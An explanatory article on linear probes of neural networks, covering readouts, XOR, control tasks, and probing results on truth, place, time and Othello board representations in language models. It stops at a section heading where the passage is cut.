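# Linear probes of neural networks: what hidden layers encode and which final layers can be replaced

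## Hidden layers, readouts and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal activity of a trained neural network to find out what information a weighted sum of that activity can recover. The network stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced these classifiers under the name "probes" and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Researchers have since used them to look for parts of speech, sentiment and signs of deception inside language models.

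The last layer of most networks is a linear classifier, with the same formula as a probe. This raises the question of whether engineers can choose this layer in advance, fit a new one later, or borrow one from another network. The answers matter for auditing a model's internals and for building systems from interchangeable parts. In both kinds of work, it is easy to mistake a high probe score for evidence about something the probe was not used to test.

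### From an input to activation vectors

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a non-linear function such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's output. The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is an activation vector, and the layer's activation vectors over all inputs make up its representation.

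Language models must first convert text into numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own, and gives each a number. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model looks up a learned vector for each number, and every token then has its own activation vector at every layer. A 100-token prompt in a 40-layer model therefore yields 4,000 activation vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about what a model represents linearly is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place inside it, the exact definition of the feature and the dataset.

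Modern language models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the stream:

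h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

So the vector after layer ℓ is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to and including ℓ have added. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. The stream is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Information that a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a probe at layer 30 may pick up something that has not changed since layer 3 added it.

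### The final layer

A readout is a map from a representation to an answer, and the backbone is the network up to the point where the readout attaches. The most familiar readout is the network's own final layer. It takes the last activation vector h and computes one score per class, called a logit, as z = Wh + b. Each row of the matrix W holds the weights for one class, and b holds a constant offset (the bias) for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, softmax(Wh + b), by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

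With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, and the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w·h is the weighted sum of the entries of h. This is logistic regression, the standard form of a linear probe.

In a language model, the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the final layer is called the unembedding matrix or output head. It holds one learned vector per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with h (*Copy-Paste Language Models*, 2026). The layer often has no bias. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), for example, gives it as softmax(Wy), where y is the last residual-stream vector after a final normalisation. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes most language models as feature extractors for a classifier whose classes are tokens. Its test models had activation vectors of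 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so a full head would hold about 201 million weights, roughly a tenth of the model.

The output head suits the last vector and often fits earlier ones badly. Researchers sometimes apply it to intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that these layers may organise their information quite differently. Elhage and colleagues found that the head interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. Layers can use the many remaining dimensions to pass information to one another, and a probe might find that information.

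### Fitting a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the set-up as two models with two datasets. The original network is trained on its own task and data, and the probe is then trained on a probing dataset, whose labels may be unrelated to that task.

The discussion under a forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, contains a typical case with its numbers. The network is LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta with a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. The inputs are 1,500 statements about cities, some true and some false, and 1,500 negated ones. A probe for truth then takes these steps:

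1. Choose a layer and a token position, run every statement through the network, and save the activation vectors. Saving them pays off, because fitting goes over the data many times. Alain and Bengio could push about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, an image classifier, but could read 6,000 saved samples a second from disk.
2. Pair each saved vector with its label, 1 for true and 0 for false, and set a fifth of the pairs aside.
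3. On the remaining 2,400 pairs, find the w and b that minimise the average cross-entropy, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. No error signal flows back into the network. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a local minimum. A penalty on large weights (regularisation) is usual, since without one the weights grow for ever whenever the classes separate perfectly.
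4. Apply the finished probe to the 600 pairs set aside.

The last step matters most because this probe has 5,121 parameters and was fitted to only 2,400 examples. With more parameters than examples, a linear classifier can almost always reproduce any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the fitting data is not evidence that the layer encodes the label. Control tasks use random labels to measure how accurate a probe can become by memorising. A label is linearly decodable from a layer, to a stated accuracy, when a linear probe reaches that accuracy on inputs it was not fitted to.

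Testing a probe on new inputs can still give misleading results. In the same discussion, some probes fitted to a copy of the network with shuffled weights scored below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no label. The post's author attributed this to how the data was split between fitting and testing. For example, if half of all statements mentioning India are true and more of the true ones land in the fitting data, more of the false ones land in the test data. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth will then do worse than chance on the test statements that mention it.

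### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe labels correctly, usually with the cut-off at p = 0.5. It depends heavily on how common each class is. If one message in a hundred is deceptive, a probe that labels every message as honest is 99% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each class, is only 50%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without depending on a particular cut-off. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two deceptive messages score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive message scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Whoever deploys the detector still has to pick a cut-off,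 and one that works well on the fitting data may work poorly after a distribution shift, when later inputs differ from that data.

Probe scores for different properties are hard to compare. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes on wav2vec2-base, a speech model, identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The paper points out that the two scores have no common scale, and that a high score shows only that the information is available. The gap therefore doesn't show that the speaker's identity shapes the representation more than the speech sound does.

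### A worked example: XOR

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits x1 and x2 is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a layer's activation vector is simply (x1, x2). A linear probe that gives positive scores to the 1s and negative scores to the 0s would need

b < 0, w1 + b > 0, w2 + b > 0, w1 + w2 + b < 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, but adding the outer two gives w1 + w2 + 2b < 0, so no such weights exist. A linear rule such as OR can get three of the four cases right, which is where the 75% baseline in the forum discussion comes from. But every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 here, because switching x1 on changes the score by the same amount whether x2 is on or off, while the correct answer changes in opposite directions.

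Now add one hidden unit that computes x1·x2. A single ReLU unit can do it, since max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The activation vector becomes (x1, x2, x1·x2), and a probe with weights (1, 1, −2) and bias −0.5 gives these scores:

| x1 | x2 | x1·x2 | Score | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

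Every sign is right. The hidden unit added no information, because x1 and x2 already determine its value. It only changed the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a raw dump of file data. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the lion in time. Probes on deeper layers often do better, even though no layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it.

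Linear decodability is also a matter of degree. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which a linear readout can recover both a single bit, x1, and its XOR with another bit, x2. The largest weight is 4 for x1 and about 13 for the XOR. If x2 is 0 throughout the data used to fit a probe, x1 and the XOR give identical labels. Regularisation then favours the smaller weights that read x1, so a probe meant for x1 is more likely to keep working when x2 varies.

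### Four separate questions

Suppose the network has the same hidden vector (x1, x2, x1·x2) but its task is only to output x1, so its final layer has weights (1, 0, 0). We now need to distinguish four questions about XOR.

The information is present, but it was already present in (x1, x2), since some function of the two bits gives the answer. Similarly, the pixels of a photograph contain whatever anyone could work out from the photograph, so showing that information is present establishes little. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that information is absent. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

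Is it linearly decodable? From (x1, x2) it is not, and from the hidden vector it is, with perfect accuracy.

A probe reads XOR from this layer without error, but the network does not use it. The final layer multiplies the third unit by zero, so deleting that unit would not change any answer. Belinkov attributes the problem to the network and the probe learning in separate steps. Once the activation vectors are saved, the network's original task plays no part in the experiment. Early work largely assumed that a network uses what a probe finds, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still cautions that a property can be decoded from a network that does not rely on it. Testing whether the network uses a property requires changing the activation vector and observing the output. Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that a property is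 present and as a source of hypotheses, but not as evidence that a model uses the property.

Replacing this network's readout weights (1, 0, 0) with (1, 1, −2) and setting the bias to −0.5 makes it compute XOR with the same backbone, even though the original network never used XOR. A successful replacement therefore doesn't show that the old readout relied on the same information.

### Three ways to replace a readout

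A fixed readout is a final layer that engineers set before training and never update, so only the backbone learns. If they fixed the final-layer weights of the XOR network at (1, 1, −1), training could still succeed by making the third unit produce 2·x1·x2. This would show that the backbone can adapt to a given final layer, but not that the same layer works on a backbone trained without it.

A refitted readout is a new final layer trained on a frozen backbone. Mathematically, it is a linear probe on the last representation, used to make predictions rather than to measure what the representation encodes. Alain and Bengio note that the last layers of an image network are specific to its dataset and need retraining for a new one. The performance of a linear refit depends on whether the new labels are linearly decodable from the backbone's output.

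An exchanged readout is a final layer, or a stack of later layers, that comes from another network. It can fail if the two networks' hidden layers use different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But a head from the unrotated model would not work on the rotated one. The same problem arises if a second XOR network has the same three hidden units in the order (x1·x2, x1, x2). With the first network's readout attached, its score is x1·x2 + x1 − 2·x2 − 0.5, which is wrong for the input (0, 1). Each network solves XOR perfectly with its own final layer, but the exchange works only after the units are reordered to match.

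## What probes have decoded, layer by layer

A layer-by-layer decoding study fits a separate probe to each layer of one network and compares their scores on the same labels. Alain and Bengio started with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and two fully connected layers. They put probes before and after almost every operation. Even before training, when all the weights were random, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% along the network, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU. Random layers can help because they produce many arbitrary non-linear combinations of the pixels, and some of these happen to suit a linear classifier, much as the extra unit x1·x2 did for XOR. So 98% probe accuracy on digits is not evidence that the network learned anything from training.

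Alain and Bengio's larger test used ResNet-50, trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. Probe error was 0.99 on the input image, 0.94 after the first block of layers, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77, where the network shrinks its image grid and doubles the number of channels. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel into a single number, so a probe had 256 inputs in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. Bigger probes can do better just because they have more inputs, but the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks with 1,024 channels, so probe size can't explain the whole trend.

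These probes used the network's own classes as labels. Training pushes the last layer to make those classes linearly separable, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product, so the last block does best, as expected. Most probes of language models look for something the model never has to output, so there is no such reason to expect the last layer to do best.

### Syntax, sentiment, place and date

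*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which probes recovered parts of speech and whole parse trees from language models. Different kinds of information peaked in different layers. The survey by Lee and colleagues reports that linear probes for sentiment do best in the middle layers and get worse toward the final ones.

The most detailed numbers concern place and date. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through the Llama-2 models and saved the activation vector of each name's last token at every layer. They then fitted linear regressions to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. At 60% of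 the model's depth, the probes scored as follows on names they were not fitted to:

| Names | Predicted value | Number of names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Coordinates | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | Coordinates | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Coordinates | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
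| Songs, films and books | Release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small non-linear probes scored at most 0.02 higher than linear ones, and scored lower on some datasets. Scores for New York were low, probably because most of the places are obscure. Putting ten random tokens in front of a name lowered the scores, but asking the model for the location made almost no difference.

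A probe could predict latitude with a high R² even if the model had nothing like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might only record which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's latitude from its training labels, use that latitude as the weight on the country's direction, and put every place at the centre of its country.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the data used to fit the probes. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. An error of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 equals guessing. In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for left-out countries. The probes tended to get the direction of a missing country right but not its exact position. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century barely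 changed the error (0.115 against 0.119). They call the result for places weak evidence of a learned map, since features for regions that cross borders could also explain it.

### The truth of simple statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected short, uncontroversial statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary. Half were in forms, such as negations, that make simple shortcuts fail. By swapping activation vectors between prompts, they found that the model holds information about a whole statement in the vectors at its last word and the punctuation after it. In the 40-layer, 13B version of LLaMA-2, they read the vector at the full stop in layer 15, where true and false statements from one dataset formed visibly separate groups. The separation appeared quickly in the early-middle layers, but later for statements joined by "and".

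The direction that separates true from false also changes with depth. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations, so a probe fitted to one set would swap true and false on the other. The two directions were at right angles around layer 12 and lined up in later layers. The early layers may encode that "Paris" and "France" belong together, whether or not the statement contains "not", and only later layers may combine this with the negation.

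Probes fitted to number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified the Spanish vocabulary statements with over 95% accuracy in the 13B and 70B models, although the datasets have little in common except truth. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes merely detected probable text. For plain statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability the 70B model assigned to the text was 0.85, but for negated statements it was −0.63. Probes fitted to distinguish probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative, so probability can't account for the results. However, the true statements are also commonly believed, so the results don't show which of the two properties the probes detect. The datasets also contain no examples of deception, so the results don't show whether the probes could detect it.

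### Why the middle layers often do best

A name such as "Lake of the Ozarks" covers several tokens. At the first layer, the last token's vector contains no information about the other tokens. Attention has to add that information before the model can combine it with what it learned about the lake in training. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probe scores fell when names were written in capitals, which changes how the tokenizer splits them. A statement takes more layers to process than a name, and a compound statement takes more still, which fits the order in which Marks and Tegmark saw true statements separate from false ones.

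Near the end, the output head has to be able to compute next-token scores from the vector. Later layers may overwrite a feature that doesn't help with that, or add so much else that a probe has trouble finding it. If they don't change the feature, the curve goes flat, as it does for place and date. This explanation is consistent with the results, but a curve of probe scores can't test it. Where a label is easiest to read also depends on whether it is close to the network's own task. ImageNet classes are easiest to read at the very end, and the board in a network that plays Othello is easiest to read near the end.

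### Othello: one network, two verdicts

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves such as "A4", without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can hardly explain this accuracy, because a version trained without the quarter of possible games that start with one of the four opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on those games.

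Li and colleagues then fitted probes to tell whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the layer. On a network with random weights the rates were 26.7% to 28.9%, so training the network seemed to have helped linear probes only a little. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of just 1.7% at layer 7, while on the random network their rates stayed above 25%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

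Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and changed the labels. Instead of black and white, their linear probes looked for "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player whose turn it is and those of the opponent. These are some of the accuracies they report, in per cent, where x0 is the first position in the network and x7 the last:

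| Probe | Labels | x0 | x1 | x4 | x6 | x7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

The XOR problem explains this too. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. For an occupied tile, "black" is therefore the XOR of "mine" and "White to move", which a non-linear probe can compute but a linear one cannot. The relative form is useful to the network because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

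The 75% is about what a probe would score by identifying every empty tile and guessing the colour of the rest. About 53% of tiles in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so such a probe would be right 53% + 47%/2, or about 76%, of the time. Empty tiles are easy to tell from occupied ones, because a tile is occupied if its name appears in the list of moves. After the first attention step, a linear probe could make this distinction with 98.9% accuracy. So the colour probes were probably detecting which tiles were occupied and almost nothing about their colour.

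The two papers' absolute scores are not comparable, although within each paper the contrast between probes is large enough to support the paper's conclusion. For black and white, Li and colleagues' error rates correspond to accuracies of 76.9% to 79.6%, somewhat higher than those of Nanda and colleagues. The random-weight baselines differ much more, at 71% to 73% for Li and colleagues and 34% to 37% for Nanda and colleagues. The lower range is close to random guessing among three labels, and well below what a probe would score by always predicting "empty" on Li and colleagues' data.

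Later work has found the same in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99% accuracy.

Li and colleagues were right that the colours were not linearly decodable, but this did not rule out a linear representation of the board in some other form. Similarly, an auditor who fits a probe for one definition of a property and gets a poor score can't rule out that the property is linearly represented under another definition, and usually has no rule book to suggest a better one.

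Even near-perfect probe scores don't fully explain how the network plays. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the output head often gave the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes first got all 64 tiles right. The network may have a simpler way to find legal moves when few empty tiles are left, although editing the represented board still changed its moves in endgames.

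### Circles, spirals and shells

Each property so far has corresponded to one direction per label, but some features need at least two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such features without choosing labels in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then grouped entries that pointed in similar directions and looked at the shapes each group produced. The days of the week and the months lay on circles, in order, in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

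A linear probe can still read many things from a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced, with day k at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), and differ in no other dimension. A straight line can separate any single day from the rest, or the weekend from the other five days, because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent. But no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. A linear regression for the day's number, from 0 to 6, reaches an R² of only 0.66 even without noise, because the number jumps from 6 back to 0. A researcher who tried only that regression might conclude that the model represented the days of the week poorly.

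Researchers disagree about whether circles count against the idea that networks represent features linearly. Lee and colleagues list them as counterexamples to the strong claim that every feature a network uses is a direction. Engels and colleagues consider them linear in that each circle lies in a small linear subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. In practice, it helps to fit probes with several outputs and look at the shape the outputs trace.

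Lee and colleagues also list spiral representations of numbers, in models such as GPT-J doing two-digit addition. A probe could recover a number's size from its position along the spiral's axis and a remainder from its position around it. Their clearest example of a nonlinear representation comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and keep updating a single vector. In one type, the GRU, token position has an onion-like representation made of concentric shells. If position depends only on the distance from the centre, a weighted sum can't recover it, because each shell extends equally far in every direction.

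The representations of dates and places are also curved. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) reanalysed Gurnee and Tegmark's data with a probe that learns its own target. An ordinary regression predicts the year itself, while Modell's method finds the function of the year that a weighted sum of the activations predicts best, then the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In Llama 2-7B, the best-predicted function of time was close to the year itself, and further functions let a linear readout roughly tell the decades apart. For places in the US, the best-predicted function was easier to predict than latitude or longitude, and many of the functions picked out individual states.

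Even when such points fit a curve, the stretches between them may be empty. Engels and colleagues had reported that mentioning an early hour moves a weekday's vector toward the previous day, and a late hour toward the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured this shift in Llama-3.1-8B. It never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The model did represent the time of day, but 99.8% of that variation lay outside the plane of the circle. They also took 49,678 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and found that the vectors clustered around seven positions, with the arcs between them unpopulated. The evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle, which could not have been distinguished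 from a continuous circle by fitting a probe only to the seven day names.

### What reaches the logits

The output head produces many more logits than the last vector h has entries. If h has 4,096 entries, any 4,096 logits whose weight vectors are linearly independent are enough to solve for h exactly. The full set of logits therefore keeps everything a linear probe could read from h. How much someone outside the model can learn depends on how many logits they see.

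Fedzechkina and colleagues measured this in three models that take both images and text. They showed each model a scene with three to ten simple objects and asked whether a certain object was in it, to be answered in one word. They then fitted linear probes to the hidden layers and to different numbers of logits for that word. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results included these:

| What the probe reads | Accuracy for the object's colour (chance 0.12) | Average error in the number of other objects (baseline 2.00) |
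|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| The logits for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| Two logits per layer of the model, about 70 to 80 in all | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Fifteen logits per layer, about 500 to 600 in all | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The two logits that decide the answer contained almost no information about colour, but fewer than 100 logits together contained as much as the best hidden layer. Colour was easier to recover when the question named it, but the probes could also read properties of the object that the question did not mention. Fedzechkina and colleagues then simulated a commercial service that reveals only the top 20 logits. Accuracy for colour dropped to between 0.37 and 0.48, still well above chance, and the probes could read some properties above chance after as few as 100 queries.

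The company running such a service may therefore reveal details of a private image that never appear in the answer. For example, a probe can estimate the number of other objects from the logits, even though that number is irrelevant to whether the scene contains a blue sphere.

### Separability that comes and goes

Most of these studies take one vector per input. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering produces thousands of vectors, and the way it represents a result can change as it reasons. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) tracked this in Ministral 3 8B Reasoning as the model worked through nested true-or-false expressions one step at a time, with up to 31 steps each. The model got 99% of final answers right this way, and 59% of the hardest ones when it had to answer immediately.

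Finding a linear classifier that separates the labels is not very informative when there are only 256 expressions and each vector has thousands of entries. The researchers therefore measured how many dimensions the separation needs. Their method projects the vectors onto random subspaces and finds the smallest number of dimensions, N*, at which a linear classifier can still separate the two classes. The "manifold capacity" is 2/N*, so it is 0.2 if 10 random dimensions are enough and 0.02 if it takes 100.

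At layer 20, the capacity for a step's result rose sharply just before the model wrote that result down, then fell back almost to the level of random labels. It rose again, less sharply, when a later step needed the result. This second rise also occurred when the prompt told the model to mask the earlier values in its working, so the model wasn't just preparing to write them out. By contrast, the accuracy of ordinary linear probes stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two steps.

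Chun and colleagues call the first state readiness and the second retention. They suggest that the model moves a result out of the way once it has used it, which would keep space free for the next computation. Their experiments track when the geometry changes, but they did not test this explanation by altering the geometry to see whether the reasoning failed. The timing is still a reason not to assume that a model keeps using a result just because the probe score stays steady. Modell found something similar for dates. Adding vectors to change the release year that Llama 2-7B gave for a song, film or book had no effect from layer 20 on, although probes could read the date there about as well as at the halfway point.

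The direction that separates true from false results also changed between when the model solved a step and when it recalled it. A probe fitted when the model solves a step may well fail at recall, even though a new probe fitted at recall would find the result.

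## Control experiments that separate the network's part from the probe's

A high probe score can come from the network's representation or from what the probe learned during fitting. Control experiments change one part of the setup, such as the labels or the network's weights, and fit the same probe again. If the score barely changes, the original result is weak evidence about what the network learned.

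### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 activations per input has 4,096 weights and a bias. To fit any set of binary labels on 4,097 inputs, it only has to satisfy 4,097 equations of the form w·h + b = ±1 in 4,097 unknowns. A solution exists for every choice of labels if no hyperplane contains all 4,097 activation vectors, which is almost always true when the vectors include a little random noise.

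Cover's theorem gives the count for larger numbers of points. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of two-class labellings that a linear classifier with a bias can fit is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In two dimensions, three points give 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every possible labelling. Four points give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16, and if the points are the corners of a square, the missing two are XOR and its opposite. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit every labelling of 4,097 points and exactly half the labellings of 8,194. The change is abrupt. At 7,800 points fewer than one labelling in 100,000 is out of reach, and at 8,600 points fewer than one in 100,000 is within reach.

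Testing on new inputs exposes such fits, because a probe cannot predict coin flips for inputs it was not fitted to. But most words in a new sentence also occur in the fitting data, so a probe that maps each word to its usual label can do well on new sentences even if the layer contains nothing about grammar beyond the word's identity.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this kind of memorising can get. They used ELMo, a language model built from recurrent layers, and probes that assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. They built the control task as follows:

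1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with common tags drawn more often so that the mix resembles the real one.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Fit the same kind of probe to the random tags and test it on new sentences.

"Dog" might become a preposition everywhere. ELMo cannot have learned this, so the probe has to learn the tag of each word separately, and it can only guess for words missing from the fitting data. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. On ELMo's first layer, the results in per cent included these:

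| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Nearly all of the extra capacity went unused on the real task, and shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, which randomly zeroes entries during fitting and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, didn't make the larger probes more selective on this task. Even the linear probe learned the random tags well enough to get 71% of words right.

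The results were less favourable to simple probes on a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. The simplest probe got 89.0% right and a probe with one hidden layer got 92.3%. However, the second probe got 93.0% on the control task, where each word always pointed to itself, to the first word or to the last. Some of its extra accuracy on the real task may still reflect information that the simpler probe could not extract, because selectivity measures what a probe is able to memorise rather than what it did memorise on the real task.

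Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The next table adds an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors. All the probes are linear, and the random-tag scores are calculated from the other two columns.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
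| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer is ahead by 0.6 points in accuracy, but the second is ahead by 5.4 in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there use it as a shortcut to the part-of-speech tag. But the reversal comes entirely from the probe's lower accuracy on random tags in the second layer. This is good evidence that words are harder to recognise in that layer, but only indirect evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

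### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which a vector R reduces the uncertainty about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected loss on new data, measured in bits, is never lower than it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the vector carries about the tag, and the probe with the smallest loss gives the tightest bound. For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT, a transformer language model from Google, had a loss of 0.23 bits.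 By this estimate, the vectors carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag.

They also think that Hewitt and Liang designed the control task badly. In real sentences, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, and this ambiguity makes tagging difficult. The control task removes the ambiguity by giving each word one tag, so a lookup table with no learned weights solves it as well as anything can. Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that memorise poorly, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

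They prove that, under their definition, BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, because two different sentences will almost never produce the same vectors. This is awkward because a perfect probe would then measure a property of English rather than of BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. They estimated that BERT's vectors held more information about part-of-speech tags in only five of eleven languages, by less than 9% each time. In Turkish, the estimate for BERT was 4.2% lower than for fastText. BERT's vectors can't actually hold less information, because each one determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. The estimate was lower because the probes had too little data to extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers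 should work out how to measure how easily information can be extracted, instead of how much there is.

The right probe depends on the question, which largely settles the dispute over how powerful probes should be. The strongest probe is best for testing whether a layer contains some information, but the answer is usually known in advance. Testing whether a linear final layer could use the information requires a linear probe, because a more powerful one could find information that such a layer couldn't use. The theory of usable information formalises this by defining information relative to a permitted class of probes. Even a restricted probe can memorise, so linear probes still need controls.

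### Description length

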